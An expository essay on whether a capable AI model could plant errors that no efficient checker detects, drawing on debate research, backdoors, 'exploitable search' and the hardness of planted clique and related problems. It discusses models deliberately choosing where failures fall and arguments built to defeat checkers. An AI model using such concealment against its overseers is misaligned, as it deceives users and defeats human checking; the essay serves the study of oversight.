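# Whether a capable model could plant undetectable errors in its own reasoning

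## What it would mean to hide an error from every efficient checker

A planted error is a flaw that somebody deliberately puts into an argument and makes look sound. It may be in the argument itself or in something the argument relies on, such as a number, a dataset or a program. Researchers in AI safety want to know whether a capable AI system could plant an error that no checker with realistic computing power would find. The checker, which tests the argument, could be a person, a program, another AI model, or several of these together. The question matters in practice because AI systems now produce software, mathematics and data analysis that even experts struggle to judge directly, as Li, Xun and colleagues point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). It also has a theoretical side, since computational complexity, the study of how much computing effort problems take, offers many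 examples of objects that contain a hidden pattern no known fast algorithm can find.

A model can't hide an error from an efficient checker if it writes out every step of its argument and a fixed rule decides whether each step follows from the ones before it. However capable the model is, the checker will find any false step by reading the argument once from start to finish, and the work grows only in proportion to the argument's length. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* makes the same observation about debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. If there are enough resources to check every step, both sides can write out their proofs in full for a checker to go over, and the debate is unnecessary.

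### Three ways out

That holds only if the checker has the resources to read every step, a mechanical rule determines whether each step is valid, and the conclusion depends only on the steps. If any of these conditions fails, an error may go undetected.

The simplest case to picture is an argument too long to check in full. Suppose an author supports a claim with ten subclaims, supports each of those with ten more, and continues for eight levels. The bottom level then holds 100 million statements. In general, q subclaims at each of d levels give q^d statements. If one statement is false, a checker who reads a thousand at random has one chance in 100,000 of finding it. Whether that falsehood matters depends on how the conclusion follows from the subclaims. If every subclaim must hold, one falsehood is enough to overturn the conclusion. Li and colleagues contrast this with a majority vote.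 Suppose an author asserts that two thirds of the papers in a field support some assumption, but fewer than half do. At least a sixth of all the papers must then be misreported, so a checker who picks one of the supposed supporters at random has at least a one in four chance of catching a misreport. If the author had instead asserted a bare majority, 50 papers out of 99, a single misreport could decide the matter, and the checker would have to read all 50 to be sure of catching it.

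Other errors survive because some steps rest on judgments that no mechanical rule can settle, such as whether a source is reliable or a statistical assumption is reasonable. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, already allowed for answers with flaws too subtle for a human judge to notice. *Theoria* (2026), which describes a method for checking informal reasoning one step at a time, gives two examples. The reasoning may start from a misreading of the problem, with "at least" in place of "at most", or a word's meaning may shift over several steps that each look acceptable alone. Even Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically, can miss a misreading. It confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. Asking more people does not reliably help either. UK AISI, the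 British government's AI Security Institute, warns that human judges may be systematically wrong on some topics, and errors that judges share do not average out.

The remaining way to hide an error is harder to see, because every step can be right. The defect is in the object that the steps describe, and no single part of that object reveals it. An engineer might argue that a program is safe to use because it passed each of its tests, and every report of a passed test might be true. But the argument also depends on the premise, usually unstated, that the program has no special behaviour on some input that nobody tried. AI models can have defects like this, called backdoors, where the model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, says that detecting a backdoor may be impossible before the trigger appears.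 The same difficulty arises with numbers and datasets. For example, a large number can be the product of two secret primes without any of its digits looking unusual.

### What the author knows

An author can have three different relations to a flaw. Here, a model "knows" something if it could produce the information with little computation from what it already has. This definition doesn't require a theory of machine minds.

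Someone who makes a large number by multiplying two secret primes can name its factors at once because they know its hidden structure. Cryptographers call the secret key that makes this possible a trapdoor.

Someone can also know that a flaw exists without knowing where it is. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Similarly, an author who uses hundreds of plausible subclaims to argue for a conclusion known to be false can know that at least one step is wrong without being able to say which. Barnes and Christiano encountered such obfuscated arguments in debates between people.

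An author who makes an honest mistake doesn't know the flaw exists. Mathematicians have believed incorrect proofs for years without anyone intending to deceive them.

These states call for different remedies. Much work in AI alignment aims at models that tell their users everything they know. If the author has a key, complete candour would expose the flaw. If the author knows only that the conclusion is false, candour would reveal that much, which is enough to stop a bad decision but gives a sceptical third party nothing to check. If the error is an honest mistake, candour reveals nothing, and the only remedy is greater competence or better checking. UK AISI adds a reason to fear deliberate errors more than accidental ones at the same rate. Standard learning theory can guarantee that a system is right on all but a small fraction of cases, but it treats the failures as random. A model that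 chooses its failures could put them where they do the most damage.

A planted error is different from a mismatch between the steps a model writes down and the steps that led it to its answer. Barnes and Christiano considered treating such a mismatch as a warning sign, but found that it would also flag honest speakers. An expert often reaches a conclusion by intuition or a shortcut, then has to build a longer argument for someone who lacks the intuition. Testing whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones therefore doesn't test whether they are good reasons, since a sound proof may not reflect how the model reached its belief, and a flawed one can be an accurate record of how the model went wrong.

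### Efficient computation, and hard problems that are usually easy

Complexity theorists call a computation efficient if its running time is polynomial in the size n of the input, growing like n² or n³ rather than 2^n. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while 2^n is about 10^30, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second some 40 trillion years. This definition is convenient but imperfect, because it also counts a running time of n^50 as efficient, even though such a computation would be impractical. For a real checker, "efficient" has to mean that it finishes within a stated limit on computation.

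The class P contains the problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP contains those where an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. In Irving and colleagues' analogy for human supervision, P stands for questions that a person can answer unaided, and NP for questions where a person can check an answer given suitable supporting material. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. A standard example is graph colouring, where the task is to give each point of a network one of k colours so that no two linked points match. Checking a colouring is quick, but finding one is NP-hard for three or more colours, and most researchers believe that P and NP differ.

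Hiding a flaw behind an NP-hard problem does not guarantee that it stays hidden, because NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and typical ones can be much easier. *Graph k-Coloring in Average Sublinear Time* (Marcussen, Pyne and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Its algorithm takes a random network of n points, drawn from all those that can be coloured with k colours, and finds a colouring in average time proportional to nk. For a fixed number of colours, that is less time than it takes to read the whole network, which has about n² entries. The algorithm colours a small random sample of points, verifies that the sample has only one possible colouring, and spreads the colours outward from there. It resorts to exhaustive search on so few networks that the average time hardly changes. The theorem applies to dense networks where k is very small compared with n, and it does not cover every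 way of generating colouring problems.

In 1978 Merkle and Hellman published an encryption scheme based on the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, and Shamir later broke it with a polynomial-time attack. Levin and Venkatesan, in *An Average Case NP-complete Graph Coloring Problem*, cite the episode as a warning and explain why NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that typical instances are hard. To prove a problem NP-hard, theorists usually translate instances of another hard problem into it using special structures. Those structures may appear in only a negligible fraction of all instances, so the hard cases can be extremely rare.

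Hiding a planted error requires a problem that is hard on average, meaning hard on typical instances drawn from a stated distribution. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) uses a version in which no efficient randomised algorithm decides such instances with a probability of success significantly above one half. The claim has to specify the distribution because changing it can make a hard problem easy. Levin and Venkatesan constructed a colouring problem on random networks that is hard on average unless every problem in NP is easy under every samplable distribution, meaning every distribution from which an efficient program can draw instances. The restriction to samplable distributions excludes nothing relevant to planted errors, because whoever plants the error has to produce the instances anyway.

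An average can also mislead in the other direction, by making a problem look hard when most instances are easy. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, recount Shamir's example of a code that an attacker can break quickly for two thirds of all keys, but only after an enormous time for the rest. The attacker's average time is huge, but the code is insecure. Hiding errors likewise requires them to be hard to find in nearly all the instances an author would use.

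Nobody knows whether ordinary worst-case hardness implies hardness of this kind. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not rule out that every NP problem is easy on the instances anyone can generate. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe results showing that, under standard assumptions, certain natural proof strategies cannot close this gap. The best partial result, proved by Hirahara in 2021, concerns the polynomial hierarchy, a larger family of problems that includes NP. It shows that if every problem in that family were easy on average, each could also be solved on even the worst inputs in about 2^(n/log n) steps, which is slightly better than exhaustive search but far from efficient. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* that closing the rest of the gap for the hierarchy is equivalent to a specific question about how far a computer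 can compress strings of data within a time limit, which they left open.

### What a checker can achieve

A checker receives one instance and has to say which of two distributions it came from. The null distribution produces ordinary random instances, and the planted distribution produces the same kind of instances with a hidden structure inserted. The checker is measured by the sum of two error rates, how often it passes a planted instance and how often it flags an ordinary one. Tossing a coin gives a sum of 1, and a perfect checker gets 0. Alexander Wein's survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) calls detection strong if the sum tends to 0 as the instances grow, and weak if it stays below 1 by some fixed margin. A flaw is undetectable when no efficient checker gets the sum much below 1. A claim that a flaw is undetectable therefore always applies to a particular class of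 checkers, and it currently depends on an unproved assumption about what they can do.

An alarm that goes off on 51 percent of flawed documents and 49 percent of sound ones is nearly worthless for checking a single document. Its rates of missed errors and false alarms add up to 0.98, compared with 1 for guessing. But if a model plants errors either always or never, and the checker has 10,000 independent outputs from it, counting the alarms shows which kind of model it is with about 98 percent accuracy. Because small advantages accumulate in this way, cryptographers require a checker's advantage over guessing to be negligible, meaning that for large instances it is smaller than one divided by any polynomial in their size. No efficient amount of repetition can then make the advantage useful. A model that planted only one error, in a document that mattered, could succeed with much weaker concealment.

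Detection is telling that a flaw exists, location is finding it, and certification is proving that there is none. A certifying procedure may answer "maybe" on flawed cases, but it must never clear one, and it must clear most sound ones. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* shows that, under mild conditions, an algorithm that certifies can also detect, and so can one that locates the hidden structure, provided the structure is recognisable once found. An algorithm that detects may still be unable to locate or certify. For example, if somebody hides a cluster with unusually many links in a random network, the total number of links may reveal that the cluster exists, while finding it remains much harder. For the planted clique problem, where every two members of the hidden group are linked, researchers believe that all three tasks become feasible at about the same group size.

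The three tasks serve different users. Someone deciding whether to rely on an argument needs only detection, since they can reject it without knowing where it fails. Someone who has to repair the argument needs location. A user for whom one undiscovered flaw would be a disaster wants certification.

Checkers often depend on answers that they cannot compute. Theorists model the source of these answers as an oracle, which a checker can query but not inspect. Li and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle that takes a question and returns yes or no, and a laboratory experiment can also serve as one. Theorists can then count queries and prove that some tasks need a great many. These proofs apply only to checkers that treat the oracle as a black box. Someone who understands why a human judge answers as they do, or who can exploit patterns in the answers, may need fewer queries. Modeling a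 source as an oracle also doesn't establish whether its answers are right.

### The argument in four premises

The case for undetectable planted errors rests on four premises:

1. In some distributions, no efficient checker can tell flawed cases from sound ones much better than by guessing.
2. A capable model can produce the flawed cases cheaply.
3. Ordinary tasks leave room for such cases.
4. The checker cannot demand a more checkable form.

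Anyone who accepts all four premises should expect that a model could put errors into useful work with little risk of detection, provided the premises hold for the same cases. A theorem about random networks supports the first premise, and a vague request for business advice supports the third, but together they support the conclusion only if the business advice can contain something with the structure of the hard random network.

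Nobody can currently prove that flawed and sound cases are indistinguishable to every efficient checker. Wein's survey explains why this is so for statistical problems such as planted clique, where proving that no polynomial-time algorithm exists would settle whether P equals NP. Researchers instead rely on the fact that long searches have found no fast algorithm, and on proofs that particular families of algorithms cannot succeed.

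If one-way functions exist, a model can create a hard problem without being able to solve it. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on random inputs, as multiplying two large primes appears to be. The model starts from a secret and works forward, while the checker has only the result, so the checker can fail even with far more computing power. One-way functions have not been proven to exist, and Bogdanov and Trevisan note that all of cryptography depends on them. UK AISI describes a similar imbalance in some debates, where a dishonest side can produce in polynomial time an argument that an honest side would need exponential time to refute. The institute lists whether AI systems will actually argue this way as a question for experiment.

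The more answers a task accepts, the more room a model has to hide an error. When a task asks for one number, the answer is fixed and the model can vary only how it gets there. A long piece of code or research advice can take an enormous number of acceptable forms. UK AISI uses the term "exploitable search" for the resulting danger, in which a model picks, from among the plausible solutions, one that does harm or opens the way to a later exploit. The user sees a good answer and has no particular reason to ask why the model chose it over the others.

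The sharpest disagreement is over how far a checker can insist on arguments in a safer form. In mathematics, a user can require a proof that Lean accepts, and reading each step once is then enough again, provided the formal statement is the intended one. Li and colleagues would do something similar in fuzzier subjects by letting a checker reject any argument that a few wrong subclaims could overturn. They think such arguments deserve suspicion anyway when each step rests on human judgment. Barnes and Christiano are less hopeful. They think experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident far more often than they can write out a supporting argument in steps a layperson could verify, and that many important decisions have no argument short or robust enough to check. If they are right, a checker who insists on a safer form will also have to reject much sound advice.

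## Planted structure: hidden patterns that are present but cannot be found

Researchers have tested the first premise, that some flaws are undetectable, most thoroughly on the problem of finding cliques in networks. A clique is a group of points that are all linked to each other, such as a set of people who are all friends. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 mutual friends among all Facebook users. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

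That claim is about worst-case networks. To study typical ones, theorists look for cliques in random graphs. A graph is a network, and its points are called vertices. Theorists draw a graph from the null distribution, written G(n, 1/2), by taking n vertices and tossing a fair coin for each pair, linking the pair if it lands heads. They draw one from the planted distribution by doing the same, then picking k vertices at random and adding every missing link among them. In both cases, the checker sees only the finished graph.

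Planting a clique takes almost no effort. The list of its k vertices is the key, because anyone who has it can confirm the clique by looking up k(k−1)/2 links. If a clique has been planted, an argument that relies on the graph being an ordinary random one has a false premise, even if all its claims about particular links are true.

### A clique of 200 among a million vertices

Small cliques arise by chance in a random graph. For large n, the biggest has about 2 log₂ n vertices, which gives 40 when n is 1,000,000, though the formula is a little too high at this size. The expected number of cliques with j vertices is the number of groups of j vertices times 2^(−j(j−1)/2), the probability that a given group forms a clique. A random graph with a million vertices has on average about 130 cliques of 33 vertices, but fewer than one such graph in 2,000 has a clique of 34. The expected number of 200-vertex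 cliques is around 2^(−17,000), so a graph that contains one almost certainly had it planted.

A checker with unlimited computing power could therefore tell the two distributions apart with almost no mistakes. Exhaustive search would be hopeless for anyone else, because there are about 10^192 ways to choose 40 vertices from a million. Building cliques one vertex at a time avoids checking most of these combinations, but the search would still encounter more than 10^44 cliques of 20 vertices that arose by chance and can't be extended to 40.

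The obvious shortcut, checking each vertex's degree (the number of links it has), does not pick out a clique this small. An ordinary vertex has about 500,000 links, with a standard deviation of 500. A clique member is linked to all 199 other members, but it would have had about half of those links anyway, so planting adds only about 100. That is a fifth of a standard deviation, and about 42 percent of ordinary vertices have more links than a typical clique member. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, credit Kučera with showing in 1995 that degrees are enough once the clique has at least a constant times √(n log n) vertices, which here means several thousand.

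### Why the square root of n matters

A checker can pool more evidence by counting larger patterns. It scores each pair of vertices +1 if they are linked and −1 if not. For a pattern such as a triangle, it multiplies the scores of the three pairs, then adds up these products over every set of three vertices in the graph. In an ordinary graph the products cancel on average, but inside a clique every product is +1.

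A pattern with v vertices fits inside the clique in roughly k^v ways. The random fluctuation in the total is about the square root of the number of places the pattern could fit in the whole graph, or n^(v/2). The signal is therefore about (k/√n)^v standard deviations, apart from a factor for the pattern's symmetries. Each extra vertex strengthens the signal if k is greater than √n, which makes the clique easy to find, and weakens it if k is smaller. For a clique of 200 in a million vertices, the signal is 0.028 standard deviations for single links and 0.003 for triangles.

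By combining many patterns, a checker can find cliques somewhat smaller than √n, which is 1,000 here. Allowing for symmetries, the number of tree-shaped patterns (those without loops) grows by a factor of about e (2.718) with each added vertex. Combining them helps when this growth outweighs the loss of signal, which happens when the clique size k exceeds √(n/e), or about 607. Deshpande and Montanari reached the same size in 2015 with a method in which vertices repeatedly pass estimates to one another. Its running time is close to the size of the graph. Kunisky and Mao extended the counting from trees to patterns with a limited number of loops, and reached a clique size of 332 in about n^2.37 steps.

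For smaller cliques, the older approach is to guess some members. For example, the checker can pick four vertices at random and keep only the vertices linked to all four. If all four belong to the clique, this keeps the rest of the clique but only one in 16 of the other vertices. That leaves about 62,500 vertices, few enough for Deshpande and Montanari's method to find the clique. But a random vertex belongs to the clique only one time in 5,000, so the checker needs around 6 × 10^14 guesses, and the whole search takes more than 10^24 steps. Kunisky and Mao's methods take considerably fewer. The step counts below use their exponents for a graph of a million vertices and leave out constant factors, which may be large.

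| Smallest clique found | Earlier running time | Running time in 2026 | Steps in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 607 | n^2 | n^2 | 10^12 |
| 332 | n^3 | n^2.37 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 215 | n^3.5 | n^2.79 | 6 × 10^16 |
| 152 | n^4 | n^3.25 | 3 × 10^19 |
| 107 | n^4.5 | n^3.72 | 2 × 10^22 |
| 76 | n^5 | n^4.20 | 2 × 10^25 |

A clique of 200 falls between the third and fourth rows, so finding it would take about 3 × 10^19 steps. That might be feasible with a supercomputer, so a clique of this size is hidden only from checkers with limited computing power.

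If both numbers are squared, giving a clique of 40,000 in a graph of a trillion vertices, the clique shrinks from 20 percent of √n to 4 percent, and the same methods need about n^5.2 steps, or 10^62. The planted clique conjecture is the stronger claim that this growth continues, so that no polynomial-time algorithm finds a clique of size n^(1/2−α) with reasonable probability, for any fixed α between 0 and 1/2.

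### What a checker can learn without finding the clique

A checker who cannot find the clique can still learn a little about whether one was planted by counting links. A clique of 200 adds 9,950 links on average to a graph that has about 250 billion, but the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 354,000. A checker who flags every graph with more links than average will flag 50 percent of ordinary graphs and 51.1 percent of planted ones. The false positive and false negative rates add up to 0.989, compared with 1 for guessing.

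Assuming the planted clique conjecture, no efficient checker can do much better than counting links. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, define a checker's advantage as the difference between how often it flags planted graphs and how often it flags ordinary ones. They proved that, under the conjecture, the best advantage an efficient checker can have is k²/n, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. In this example, k²/n is 0.04. Nagda and Raghavendra (2025), in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, also worked out the constant, which gives a best advantage of about 0.011 here, the same as counting links achieves.

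These bounds apply when each vertex joins the clique independently with probability k/n, so the clique's size varies slightly around 200. For a clique of exactly 200 vertices, the question is open, because Hirahara and Shimizu's bound for fixed sizes is useful only below n^(1/3), or 100 vertices. In *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, an informal note on the same work, Shimizu regards the two versions as essentially equivalent but doesn't know how to prove it.

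The proof shows how to turn a weak checker into a strong one. Given a graph, one can hide it at random inside a larger random graph or keep only a random part of it. Either way, the new instance still contains a clique if the original did. The weak checker is run on many such instances, and the majority answer is taken. If the checker's advantage were noticeably above k²/n, this vote would give near-certain detection, and a further step would then find the clique itself, contradicting the conjecture. Small errors in such assumptions can matter. Some 2022 results relied on the assumption that no efficient checker has an advantage above 1/n, which simply counting links refutes. Hirahara and Shimizu pointed this out and showed how to repair the assumption.

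An author who plants cliques repeatedly risks detection, because a checker's small advantage on each graph accumulates. Suppose a checker has a batch of graphs that are either all ordinary or all planted. If they are planted, counting the links in about 11,000 of them reveals an excess of three standard deviations. However, the checker must know exactly how many links to expect in ordinary graphs. If the coin flip that decides each link came up heads with probability 0.50000002 instead of 0.5, it would add as many links as the clique does, and hardly any real source of data is understood that precisely.

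The author may also be able to choose a planted distribution that is harder to detect. Nagda and Raghavendra proved, again assuming the conjecture, that for any constant D an efficient program can generate graphs with large cliques on which every efficient checker has an advantage below n^(−D). They adjust the usual planted distribution slightly so that simple pattern counts look normal, then add noise that leaves the cliques nearly as large as before. A checker would need at least about n^D graphs to detect the planting. D has to be fixed in advance, but it can be large enough that n^D exceeds any particular checker's budget. Repeated testing is therefore a defence against the standard way of planting cliques, but premise 1 does not depend on the cliques being planted that way.

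### When one can detect a pattern but not locate it

A planted dense subgraph is a hidden group of vertices with unusually many links among them. Suppose that each pair of vertices in a graph of a million is linked with probability 0.5, except that within a hidden group of 10,000 the probability is 0.525. The group adds about 1.25 million links, which is 3.5 standard deviations of the graph's total. A checker who flags any graph with at least half that excess will miss about 4 percent of planted groups and wrongly flag about 4 percent of graphs without one. But each member of the group has on average only 250 more links than an outsider, half the standard deviation for a single vertex, so a vertex's number of links gives little indication of whether it belongs to the group.

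*Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* (2023) gives evidence that no cleverer method closes this gap. It uses a reduction, which translates instances of one problem into instances of another. For a range of group sizes and densities, counting links reveals that the group exists, but an efficient way to locate it would also solve a version of planted clique in which the solver gets a partial hint about where the clique is. Researchers believe this version is hard too. Similar groups appear in a model of financial products where a seller secretly concentrates bad assets in a few of the products.

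Some shapes are much easier to locate than others. In *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs*, Huleihel (2026) studied arbitrary patterns planted in a dense random graph. Methods based on counting patterns fail to locate the planted shape when it has far fewer than √n links per vertex, but they succeed above that level for many evenly linked shapes. Paths and stars appear to be efficiently locatable whenever the graph contains enough information to locate them. A small pattern in a large graph is therefore not always hard to find.

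### Why an honest author may be unable to prove the absence of a flaw

Suppose an honest author generates an ordinary random graph with a million vertices and wants to prove that it contains no clique of 200. The claim is almost certainly true, but the author has no efficient way to prove it. A standard method takes the table of +1 and −1 scores, puts +1 along the diagonal, and computes its largest eigenvalue. No clique can be larger than this eigenvalue, which is about 2√n, or 2,000, for a random graph. The author can therefore rule out cliques much larger than 2,000 but not a clique of 200, even though the largest clique has only about 33 vertices.

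Hirahara and Shimizu consider an efficient procedure that rules out cliques of size n^(1/2−α) in at least a 1/p(n) fraction of random n-vertex graphs, for some polynomial p. They show that if one exists, another efficient procedure can do so in all but an exponentially small fraction, though perhaps for a different α. Such a procedure would disprove the planted clique conjecture, but it is not known whether disproving the conjecture would yield such a procedure.

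Logical formulas show the same difficulty. Consider a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, where each condition names three variables and forbids one of the eight combinations of their values. A given assignment satisfies a random condition with probability 7/8. With ten conditions per variable, the expected number of assignments that satisfy the whole list is 2^n × (7/8)^(10n), or about 0.53^n, so almost every such list is contradictory. Uriel Feige proposed in 2002 that, for any fixed number of conditions per variable, however large, no efficient algorithm can recognize most random lists as contradictory without sometimes mislabeling a satisfiable one.

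Efficient certification becomes possible when there are about n^1.5 conditions. With a million variables, that means a billion conditions, compared with the ten million in this example. More computing time reduces the number needed, but slowly. In *Solving Random Planted CSPs Below the n^{k/2} Threshold*, Basu, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off for a related task, where somebody chooses a secret assignment and then writes only conditions that it satisfies. Their algorithm finds a satisfying assignment in n^(O(ℓ)) steps once there are about n × √(n/ℓ) × log n conditions, where ℓ is a number the user chooses. Reducing the number of conditions to a hundredth requires an ℓ ten thousand times as large, and the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with ℓ.

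In October 2026 an algorithm refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which said that solving such formulas takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. The algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so it does not refute Feige's hypothesis. Lance Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the standard solvers in practice.

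For some questions, researchers can work out quite precisely the best limit an efficient algorithm can certify. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) consider random graphs where every vertex has the same small number of links. They study what upper limit an efficient algorithm can certify on the number of links that cross between two groups when the vertices are split in two. If a graph with an unusually large number of crossing links passes every efficient test for randomness, then no efficient algorithm that is always correct can certify a limit below that number for random graphs. The team found such graphs with as many as 163 vertices using AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves computer programs by trial and selection. Earlier computer searches had reached only ten vertices. Together with better certification algorithms, the new graphs brought the known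 upper and lower bounds on the best certifiable limit to within the third decimal place of each other. The lower bound relies on a conjecture that no efficient algorithm can tell graphs of this kind from random ones.

A checker who accepts only certified objects would therefore reject almost every honestly generated random graph or formula. The author could instead offer evidence of the object's origin. If the coin tosses used to generate a graph came from a public source that nobody controlled, nobody could have planted a clique. But the checker then has to trust a record of how the graph was made, and many objects have no such record.

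### The evidence that planted clique is hard

Most of the evidence comes from failed attempts. In 1992 Jerrum proved that a natural random search, which moves from clique to clique by adding and removing vertices, cannot find planted cliques much smaller than √n. In 1998 Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov gave a polynomial-time method for finding cliques whose size is any fixed fraction of √n, however small. Nobody has since found a polynomial-time method that works when that fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows. The 2026 algorithms are faster for each fixed fraction, but their running time still outgrows every polynomial as the fraction shrinks towards zero.

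Theorists have also proved that whole families of algorithms fail. The pattern counts described earlier belong to one such family, the low-degree polynomials. A polynomial here is any weighted sum of products of the +1 and −1 scores, and its degree is the largest number of scores multiplied together. To test whether a problem is hard, researchers calculate how far the average value of the best polynomial shifts between the null and planted distributions, relative to its typical size under the null. They usually allow degrees up to about log n. If this relative shift tends to zero, they take it as evidence that no efficient algorithm can detect the pattern.

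The low-degree method is popular because it replaces a claim about all algorithms with a feasible calculation. According to *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, low-degree polynomials tend to capture the best known tools for problems of this kind. They fail for planted cliques much smaller than √n. Extending that failure to every efficient algorithm requires a further conjecture, and *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* refutes one general version of it. The link between low-degree polynomials and efficient algorithms is firmer for planted clique. Nagda and Raghavendra show that if the planted clique conjecture holds, no efficient checker beats the best low-degree polynomial by more than a vanishing proportion.

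Statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data, also fail below √n. The sum-of-squares method, which searches for a proof that no large clique exists using inequalities between polynomials of limited degree, fails there too, though Kunisky and Mao note that this result doesn't cover a narrow range just under √n. *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (Mosievskiy and Reyzin, 2026) extends results of both kinds to graphs with several separate planted cliques. Together, these failures are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the families of algorithms overlap and many of their members exploit the same patterns.

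Reductions provide another kind of evidence. Researchers have translated planted clique into statistical problems, such as finding a few variables that explain most of the variation in a dataset, or finding a block of unusually high values in a table of noise. An efficient method for those problems, in the ranges the translations cover, would also find planted cliques. So people working on those problems have also been testing the conjecture, often without being interested in cliques.

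Hirahara and Shimizu's equivalences make the long record of failure more informative. If the conjecture were false, efficient algorithms would find cliques somewhat smaller than √n almost every time. If it is true, an efficient algorithm's chance of success is smaller than one divided by any polynomial, so an algorithm that kept succeeding on even one graph in a million as the graphs grew would disprove it. Hirahara and Shimizu also proved that the conjecture is equivalent to the worst-case claim that finding large cliques is hard even in graphs that no short computer program could generate. This claim resembles the well-known NP-hardness of finding large cliques, but it is a stronger assumption because the hard graphs must have almost no regularity for an algorithm to exploit.

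### Planting in graphs that are not purely random

In the standard model, fair coin tosses determine every edge outside the clique. Real data seldom look like coin tosses, and someone who plants a flaw on purpose has no reason to keep the rest random. Theorists study such cases with semi-random models, where an adversary may change parts of a random graph before the checker sees it.

In the mildest model, the adversary may only remove links that don't join two clique members. This can defeat a checker who relies on degrees, even though the clique stays intact and the rest of the graph thins out, because the removals can leave clique members with fewer links than anyone else. Huleihel proved that a more robust method, which efficiently approximates a search for the location that best fits the planted shape, keeps its guarantees. Removing outside links only makes the competing locations fit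 worse.

Guruswami and Wang (2025), in *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property*, studied a much stronger adversary. Links between the clique and the rest of the graph are still random, but the adversary chooses every link among the vertices outside the clique. Their efficient algorithm works for cliques down to about √(n log n), or roughly 4,000 vertices in a graph of a million. Steinhardt had shown that below √n, even unlimited computing power cannot identify the planted clique, because the adversary can fill the rest of the graph with other cliques that could equally well be the planted one.

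Hardness results for the standard model carry over to these more powerful adversaries, because they can always choose to leave the graph alone. Guarantees for checkers do not carry over in the same way, so a checker that does well on randomly planted test cases may still miss a flaw planted by someone who also altered its surroundings.

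## How far the hardness assumptions can be trusted

Each theorem about undetectable flaws shows that a flaw stays hidden if a particular problem is hard, so its conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption. In 2026 researchers and AI systems refuted two widely used hardness assumptions and weakened a third. Several others, including planted clique, remained unrefuted.

### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

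In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with everything theorists could prove. They differ in how hard NP problems are and in who can produce the hard instances.

| World | What is true there | What someone planting errors could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP | Nothing, since a checker could quickly find any flaw it would recognise |
| Heuristica | NP has hard instances, but typical ones are easy | Very little, since hard instances are themselves hard to find |
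| Pessiland | Typical instances can be hard, but one-way functions do not exist | Produce hard instances, but without knowing their solutions |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Produce hard instances and keep a key to them |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Also let other people produce instances that only the author can solve |

A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica and leave the other four worlds open. Undetectable errors need at least Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist. Oded Goldreich showed in 1990 that one-way functions exist exactly when an efficient program can draw from two substantially different distributions that no efficient checker can tell apart. This is almost the definition of an undetectable planted error, with flawed cases in one distribution and sound cases in the other. The argument's first premise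 is therefore a stronger claim than P ≠ NP.

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. P ≠ NP itself remains unproven. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but with only plus signs, in polynomially many steps. A real checker can also compare numbers, inspect single digits and choose its next step accordingly. The theorem also concerns computing one quantity exactly for every matrix, which is a different task from recognising flaws in typical cases.

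### A rule for predicting hardness, and how it failed

For many problems, researchers have no reduction from planted clique or from a cryptographic problem. They rely instead on the low-degree method, in which they treat a small shift in the best low-degree polynomial's average as evidence of hardness. In a 2018 thesis, Samuel Hopkins proposed conditions under which, if these polynomials fail, every efficient algorithm should fail too.

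For graphs, the low-degree conjecture had three conditions: a fair coin toss decides each link in the null distribution, the planted distribution treats all vertices alike, and noise redraws a small fixed fraction of the links at random before the checker sees the graph. The conjecture was that if the shift then stays bounded for polynomials of degree slightly above log n, no polynomial-time checker can tell the two distributions apart almost without error.

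Hopkins needed the noise to exclude problems like systems of linear equations. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* describes the task of telling random equations from equations with a hidden solution. Low-degree polynomials fail at this task, but Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of cancelling one unknown at a time, solves it quickly. Elimination fails when a few of the equations are wrong, because each cancellation spreads the errors. Noise seemed to rule out all such algebraic methods. Researchers then used the conjecture as evidence that many problems are hard, including finding communities in networks, and that some cryptographic protocols are secure.

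The same 2025 paper refuted a broader version of the conjecture, in which polynomials of degree D stand in for algorithms that take about n^D steps. It constructed graphs on which polynomials of degree close to n have zero advantage. Under the conjecture, recognising these graphs would take nearly exponential time. Yet a checker can do it in quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)) steps, which is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential. The standard version, about polynomial-time checkers, remained open for another year.

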